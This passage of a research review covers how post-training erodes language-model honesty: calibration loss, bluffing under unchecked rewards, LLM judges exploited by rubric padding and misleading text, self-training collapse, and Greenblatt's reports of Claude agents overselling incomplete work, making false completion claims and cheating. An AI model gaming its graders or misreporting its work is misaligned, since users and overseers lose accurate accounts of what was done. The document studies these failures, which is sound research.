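Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

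OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are the best-known comparison of calibration at different stages of training. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were well calibrated after it had learned to predict text and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues attribute the good calibration to how text prediction is scored. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its score, so training tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, without this pressure to correct them.

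Later research found the same deterioration in other models. *BaseCal* (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 2 on trivia questions after successive stages of training. It attributes overconfidence both to RLHF and to instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so a reward can't be the only cause. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

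Overconfidence also grows when the verifier is sound. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on maths problems. A model that averages 90% confidence and gets 55% of answers right has an error of at least 0.35. Every model tested had an error above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks made the overconfidence worse. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not encourage the model to match its confidence to its accuracy.

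All these measurements rely on an answer key. Nobody can draw the same calibration curve for essays or research plans, because they have no key showing which claims were right. It is reasonable to expect models to be overconfident there too, since the training methods are similar, but how overconfident is unknown.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer who has the answers can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

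c − (q − c)².

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% confidence receives an average reward of 0.36, while a model that states 95% receives about 0.24. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

A model that has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence scores p² on average, so it always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence avoids any calibration penalty but scores zero.

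For hard-to-check work, c would have to be the judge's verdict. If an answer is right half the time and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, the model maximises its reward by stating 80% confidence. It would learn to predict how often it convinces the judge, and a reader would mistake this for its chance of being right.

### A model's estimate and its claim

An overconfident model may have a poor estimate of what is true, or it may have a good estimate but output claims that don't match it. *Machine Bullshit* tried to distinguish these two cases. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

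In its marketplace test, a shopper sees only the prices of three products and asks a chatbot whether they have a particular feature. The chatbot has more information, which may confirm the feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. In one example, a shopper wanted an OLED television, and the listings for two of the three sets didn't mention the type of screen. The chatbot originally told the shopper so. After RLHF, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

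The researchers created 3,600 scenarios and compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Chatbot's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

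When information was missing, the better answer was to admit doubt. Llama-3-8b did this 62.3% of the time before training and only 9.7% of the time after. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability of the first token of its reply. Another language model classified what the chatbot had told the shopper. The Bullshit Index is then

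1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the estimated belief and the claim. If claims follow beliefs closely, the index is near 0. It is also near 0 if the model consistently claims the opposite of what it believes, which the researchers would call lying. An index near 1 means that the claims and the beliefs are almost unrelated. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it.

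The increase in false claims is clear, but the index is harder to interpret, because the correlation it is based on also falls when a model says yes to nearly everything. If a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, its index is 0.13. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raises the index to 0.62. The lower cut-off is bad for the shopper, but the model isn't indifferent to the truth, because every claim still depends entirely on its belief. The table suggests that some of this happened, since the trained model still claimed absent features less often than present ones.

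Similar caution applies to the very high scores for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987) on a second set of scenarios. All of those scenarios involved a product with a known drawback, so the truth hardly varied and the claims had little to correlate with.

The probability of a token is also a doubtful measure of belief. *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges the objection, from Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and replies that it needs only an "effective belief", meaning how the system represents reality internally. A more practical problem is that post-training may make these probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises evidence that it does, and that the confidence a tuned model states in words is better calibrated than its token probabilities. Part of the change in the index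 could therefore come from less informative probabilities.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the opposite view. It measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then let the model abstain on the same questions and tested whether confidence predicted its choices after controlling for difficulty. It concludes that confidence does influence whether the model abstains, so the probabilities are more than a by-product, at least in quizzes. The experiment did not test whether confidence also governs how a chatbot describes a television.

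### Claims that pay without proof

Some claims are easier to disprove than to prove. Naming one important missing paper is enough to show that a literature review is incomplete, but it is hard to confirm that nothing important is missing. Similarly, a single failed test proves that a program is faulty, but no number of successful tests proves that it is correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns when a claim that can't be checked still earns a reward. In their coding task, the model reads a Python function and can call it correct, which earns b points even if the function is buggy. Or it can call the function buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which earns r points if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. The researchers could have caught false claims of correctness by running hidden tests, but they deliberately left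 those tests out of the reward. Their main task, a set of logic puzzles, has the same structure.

| Task | Earns b without a check | Earns r if the check succeeds | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that shows the fault | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini |
| Logic puzzles | "The conclusion follows", without a proof | "It doesn't follow", with a list of everything that does | Qwen2.5-3B |
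| School maths | "I don't know" | An answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Training again favours whichever kind of answer scores above the average for its problem. If a confirmed bug earns a reward of r and an unchecked "correct" earns b, honest attempts that succeed with probability p earn pr on average. The simplest prediction is that a model stays honest when pr is greater than b and learns to bluff otherwise. The Qwen coding model started with a success rate of 0.735, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b for it to stay honest.

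Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven combinations of task and starting model. They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the problems where bluffing was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs with ratios well below 1 did, but some with ratios just below 1 recovered, because practice improved the honest attempts and raised p. In all four runs on the easier logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

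The researchers tested whether improvement explained the recovery by replacing the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded honest attempts at random, at the untrained model's success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with a real checker survived and two ended in between.

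The problems on which the unchecked claim is true complicate the simple prediction. Training on correct programs teaches the model to say "correct", and this carries over to buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the push from problems where "correct" is the right answer. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles those problems. In runs slightly above the simple threshold, honesty may therefore fall before it rises. In the coding runs at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

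Increasing the reward for bug reports isn't a complete solution. At a reward ratio of 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct by the end of training, down from 80% and 74% before it. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a high reward and reduced it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or above in three runs. When models were trained at the reduced ratio from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

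They also tested whether the bluffing models still distinguished true conclusions from false ones internally. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe to the internal activity of the model for the easier logic puzzles. In ten later models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe ranked a true conclusion above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the Bullshit Index that a model can retain a distinction its answers no longer reflect. But it comes from artificial puzzles, and Wen and colleagues' probe found almost nothing in models trained on more natural tasks.

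The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds are each based on a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov say the condition is untested on open-ended work, where there may be no equivalent of a failing input to submit.

The school maths experiment applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers directly, with "I don't know" as the safe choice. The model started with about 70% accuracy, so abstaining should score better on average once the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it stopped almost entirely in both runs. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model should abstain only where it is unsure, but a harsh penalty can teach a small model to abstain even on problems it would usually get right.

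## Language models and rubrics as judges

A checker can confirm a bug report by running the program, but a person or a model has to read a medical explanation to score it. In one medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model made five passes through 12,519 questions and answered each one 16 times per pass, producing about a million answers. A doctor who spent one minute on each answer would need about eight years of full-time work. The run used a language model as the judge and took a day and a half.

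A reward model can read as quickly as an LLM judge, but the judge works from written instructions, so developers can change what it rewards by editing those instructions.

### Scoring with a checklist

The simplest instruction is to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced this single impression with a rubric for each question. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward for k criteria is

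r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues count these weights as positive in the total and award the points when the fault is absent.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A shortened version of its rubric might give 5 points for recommending a cautious partial dose, 4 for explaining why doctors don't correct the whole deficit at once, and −1 for failing to mention the danger of correcting it too fast. Avoiding that penalty counts as 1 point, so an answer that gives the right dose and mentions the danger, but never explains why the dose is partial, scores (5 + 0 + 1) / 10, or 0.6. If the judge treats the warning as implying the explanation, the same answer scores 1.

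Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics from reference answers for about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model did best when the judge saw the whole rubric and chose one overall rating, instead of adding up fixed weights. Compared with ratings given without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It also raised accuracy by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

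A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared several sources of reward:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the reference answer, since a judge given a reference answer but no rubric did almost as well as a judge given a rubric written without a reference answer. Some of the HealthBench gains may come from the model learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

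Gunjal and colleagues found that models scored 37.2% whether or not they were trained with criteria for faults. They suspect that the language models wrote these criteria poorly, because a useful one has to anticipate the mistakes a model will make.

Rubrics can also help when an answer key exists. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some developers use them to penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In one project the survey describes, combining automatic checks on closed questions with rubrics on open ones worked better than using either alone. Developers have since used rubric rewards to train models that write research plans.

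### Points the judge should not have awarded

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on "Rubrics as Rewards", studied how such training goes wrong. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (weak or strong). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects but cost much more to run.

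Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training judge credited but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Newly credited points that every reference judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63%, rising to 75% |
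| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the points the medical model gained late in training were undeserved. Its score from the reference judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while its score from the weak judge kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher reference scores, but the share of their new points that was undeserved grew by about as much.

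The share of undeserved points can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. Once a model has met the criteria it can meet, it has fewer deserved points left to gain, so undeserved ones make up more of the total even if their number stays constant. The HealthBench results are more convincing because GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, graded them against criteria from another source. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its scores.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

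Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 undeserved points and used language models to sort them by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, as in the bicarbonate example. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these errors, but a policy can still exploit the same kinds.

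The two judges differed only slightly in how well they agreed with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, scoring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge scored 80 in both, about the same as the individual reference judges. This small gap in ordinary grading accompanied a large difference in training, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it.

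### What the rubric left out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the criteria cover only some of what matters. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the untrained model's answers on 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

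The judges who had no rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. When judges had no rubric, all four trained models lost to their untrained versions. The losses were smaller for models trained with the strong judge, but even the best model, trained on science questions with that judge, won only 37.6% of its comparisons.

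Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms, advice to see a doctor or plain language. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something, such as false statements or invented requirements. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about anaemia, but not every false or irrelevant sentence that a model might add.

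The trained model's answers changed in the way such a rubric would encourage. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Credit for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of the available weight, while credit for avoiding things fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

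Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the rubric's criteria for what to include also contained more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong stayed about the same. Suppose a model makes 10 claims and gets one wrong. At the same error rate, it would get three wrong out of 30. It can earn credit for many of the 20 extra claims, while the two extra errors don't lower its score unless a criterion covers them.

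The comparison without a rubric was not neutral, however, because its judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer the training had produced. Judges with different instructions might have penalised long answers less.

The explanation based on the criteria's balance is also untested. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding errors, and they describe their evidence as correlational. When they repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where 76.1% of the criteria's weight rewards inclusion, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They say this smaller drop is consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. But in both comparisons the model had been trained on the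 original rubrics, and the quality ratings came from judges who saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain why those ratings fell less.

Each main configuration had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. The reference judges are also language models, not doctors.

### Knowing when to stop

Using three leading models to check every criterion throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write answers. They then measured how probable the policy would find those same answers with and without the rubric. The signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, is the average per token of

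log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric).

The value is normally negative. It rises towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written if it had seen the rubric.

Within each run, the signal closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the signal stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training reward, in contrast, was highest at or near the end. A developer could therefore have stopped training at roughly the right time without using a reference judge.

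Stopping on time helped only slightly in these runs. For the three sizes of medical model trained with the weak judge, stopping at the signal's peak left the reference score at most 0.13 points below its best on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the peak of the training reward left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

The signal also can't detect faults in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble the ones it writes when given the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the trained models lost to the untrained ones when judges had no rubric.

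### A reference judge that was fooled too

Developers could also have the training judge reason before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller models as judges to reproduce its scores. They also trained the reasoning judges on the reference judge's written reasoning.

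Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking severely. Its training reward rose, usually to the maximum of 9, while its score from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Penalising the policy for moving far from the starting model did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by the reference judge.

Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters seemed to avoid the problem. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The judges' accuracy before this training would not have predicted the difference. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8.

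Liu and colleagues then inspected roughly 100 outputs from one of these policies. The model had not done what the user asked, and had learned to add text that misled the judge about what a good response would be. The judge's instructions already warned against such attempts. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, including with rules against this pattern, but the reference judge still gave the outputs high scores.

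The outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% in creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Another version, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

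Someone who saw only these scores, and not the outputs, would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Gao and colleagues' method of treating a stronger judge as the truth would not have revealed the failure, because the training judge and the reference judge had the same weakness.

The reasoning judges' training may help explain the shared weakness. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only to match the reference judge's scores, not to imitate its reasoning, policies fooled the training judge but not the reference judge. Imitation may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its skill. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, although it had no part in the training. But it is an OpenAI model, like the reference judge, so the result doesn't establish that a judge from another company would have failed. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of judges from three companies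 offers some protection against shared weaknesses, particularly because an undeserved point counted towards the reference score only if all three judges made the same mistake.

A person could easily recognise these outputs. The longer medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study are harder to catch because they address the question and most readers can't tell which of the extra claims are wrong.

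### One criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report better results from changing the rubric during training. They first trained models on a single criterion for good fiction, such as a coherent plot. The models kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, before training on the current one lowers overall quality much. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with three in use the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

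They also replaced scores with comparisons. For each criterion, the judge compares every answer with the other answers to the same prompt, and an answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. With eight answers, one that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The judge has to choose between the answers even if it would have given all eight full marks.

The main model had 4 billion parameters, and its judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most rubric studies have, because the annotators had no part in the training.

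Training with comparisons instead of scores mattered more in fiction, while adding criteria gradually mattered more in medicine. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the model trained with the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original. The win rate was 69.6% after training with comparisons and a fixed rubric, and 57.5% with scores and a fixed rubric. In medicine, the full method improved HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for gradually added criteria with ordinary scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues think comparisons help less in medicine because a judge can more easily score a criterion such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.

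The medical improvement was still measured with a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' models also improved on HealthBench, but judges without a rubric rated their answers lower. Motwani and colleagues did not report a comparison by judges without a rubric for their medical models.

### Models that reward their own answers

Using a copy of the policy as the judge raises the question of how much a model can teach itself. Most research on this uses maths and science problems whose answers are known but hidden from the model during training.

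In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters attempt each maths problem 32 times. The training program treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that reached it. This can work even when most attempts are wrong. If 40% reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, none with more than 10%, the right answer will almost always win the vote. But if 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win and be rewarded. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start moves towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

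Early in training, the vote worked well. With two of three sets of training problems, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the true answers. With all three, its peak accuracy was roughly twice that of the original model. On the third set, 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Its reward from the vote jumped at the same time, because attempts that always give the same answer agree perfectly.

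*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula, and both answers earned the full reward.

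*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that the same answer spreads across problems through parameters that affect every answer at once, for example by making the model more likely to output a particular number. The vote on one problem can't explain this spread by itself. The whole training set reinforces a shared tendency like this, while a change that helps with only one problem is reinforced by that problem alone. When the researchers removed this shared direction, the collapse did not happen, and it returned when they put the direction back. The collapse was also worse with larger training sets.

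In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training on a small set of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. On larger sets, every method they tried improved the model and later damaged it, including methods that rewarded confidence instead of agreement. How soon the damage began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and engineering choices made little difference.

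Known answers can prevent the damage. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers excluded problems that the majority answer got wrong. They could identify these problems only because they had the true answers. The accuracy of the majority answers had been falling steadily before the collapse, but a developer without an answer key would not have seen the decline.

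Researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which models improved even with meaningless rewards, or because they had already seen the test problems. An early gain therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes.

Voting is also little use for essays or research plans, because two good essays don't end in the same answer. A model can still grade such work, and this helps if it recognises quality better than it produces it. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models pick the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than ordinary ones. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a model could keep improving without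 collapse on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Medical explanations often lack that advantage. A copy of the model may identify the clearer of two explanations, but if the model regularly gets a drug's dose wrong, its copy will probably mark the wrong dose as correct.

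## Agents that oversell unfinished work

A judge scoring an agent often can't see all of the work, as it can when scoring a medical explanation. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and it may work on one task for hours. Few people read everything an agent did. Most read its final report instead, and because the agent also writes that report, it can raise their opinion of the work by improving the report alone.

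In a typical failure, an agent completes seven parts of a ten-part task and writes a long report about those seven. The report leaves out the other three or lists them near the end as future work. Every sentence in it may be true, but most readers would conclude that the agent had finished the task.

### One researcher's experience

Ryan Greenblatt described this behaviour in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research blog post from April 2026 based mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mainly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

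In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some software to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the software continued to use the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the software, the model said it hadn't.

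Other cases were similar. In one, a model wrote questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neatly formatted sample and raised no concerns, but it identified the fault immediately when asked whether there were any issues. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, and the model reported that the job was done.

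Greenblatt thinks these quick admissions may mean that the model knew at some level that the work was incomplete, though he is unsure whether it could access that knowledge while writing the report. The question may also have led the model to find the fault, since it directs the model to look for one. He found that models sometimes took a request for review as a hint that there was a problem, and one repeatedly asked him where the problem was when there was none.

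When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often called it a documented limitation or said they had run out of time, although they had no deadline. They responded much better to a hint from a human user. They almost never expressed doubt about the quality of their work. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. But when he required Opus 4.5 to declare that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, the declaration was sometimes false, and he calls those statements lies.

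Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, because the problem tends to appear after a model has done a lot of work. He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, which cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, but by then he was also giving the models tasks on which cheating seemed more likely.

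This account is one person's experience and contains no systematic counts. Greenblatt often ran agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks close to the limit of what they could do, and he expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. In many of his examples, he can't tell whether the cause is a bad tendency or a lack of ability. A reader of Redwood Research's blog who had met similar problems asked how anyone could distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader added that recognising one's own limits is also an ability, and that current models largely lack it. Another reader reported that agents in the AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue assigned goals, had recorded exercises in a hacking challenge as completed without doing them.

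### Asking a second AI to check

A user who doubts an agent's report can ask another copy of the model to review the work. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases, particularly when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, reviewers were often misled by the same reports that would mislead a person. Reviewers were occasionally misled even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, and those without such instructions missed much more. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews more lenient.

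In one project, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise the same score by different approaches, then asked a model to merge the approaches and describe how they differed. One approach scored well only because it cheated. A careful reader could have worked this out from the details in the model's summary, but the summary didn't call it cheating. Greenblatt spent time merging and tuning the mixture before he found out. When he asked, the model immediately confirmed the cheating.

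Reviewers' ratings were also a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. A run that cheats and exaggerates achieves less but looks better, so choosing the best-reviewed run can select for exaggeration, just as best-of-n sampling selects overrated answers. Reviewers seemed to judge projects less accurately when the agents had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on. Greenblatt suspects that the agents had in effect optimised against one type of review, which made a slightly different type less reliable too. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a policy trained against one judge also fooled a stronger one.

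Greenblatt estimates that instructions and reviews he adapted to each problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of the behaviour and about 50% of a related one. These measures depended on his judgement of what was going wrong, and some had side effects. For example, a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 less useful overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps.

### Grading as the suspected cause

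Greenblatt's main hypothesis is that developers grade hard-to-check tasks poorly during reinforcement learning. The models tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to test. He guesses that training rewarded them for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had done so.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a judge detects 90% of visible failures but only 30% of the parts an agent silently skips, and deducts one point for each fault it detects. An agent that succeeds on a difficult part 40% of the time loses 0.54 points on average by attempting it and 0.30 points by silently skipping it. Attempting the part scores better only if the agent succeeds more than 67% of the time. If the agent skips the part and admits it, it loses a full point, so it also scores better by not mentioning the omission.

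The hypothesis is plausible, but Greenblatt presents it as a guess, and confirming it would require comparing models trained under different grading. He also considers other incentives that could teach a model to finish early even if the grading were otherwise sound, such as penalties for long outputs or automatic failure for running out of room in the context window. Models also seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade, a related problem that he thinks has partly separate causes.

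He calls the overall tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that an AI tries to look as if it has performed well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a mixture of habits that scored well in training, and he doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage.

One commenter on a forum version of the post thought that this was too charitable and that everything Greenblatt described fits an AI trying as hard as it can to do what training would have rewarded. Another worried more about lack of ability. If developers removed the tendency to oversell, an AI that still couldn't solve hard problems might produce solutions that looked good both to people and to itself, and users would have fewer signs that something was wrong.

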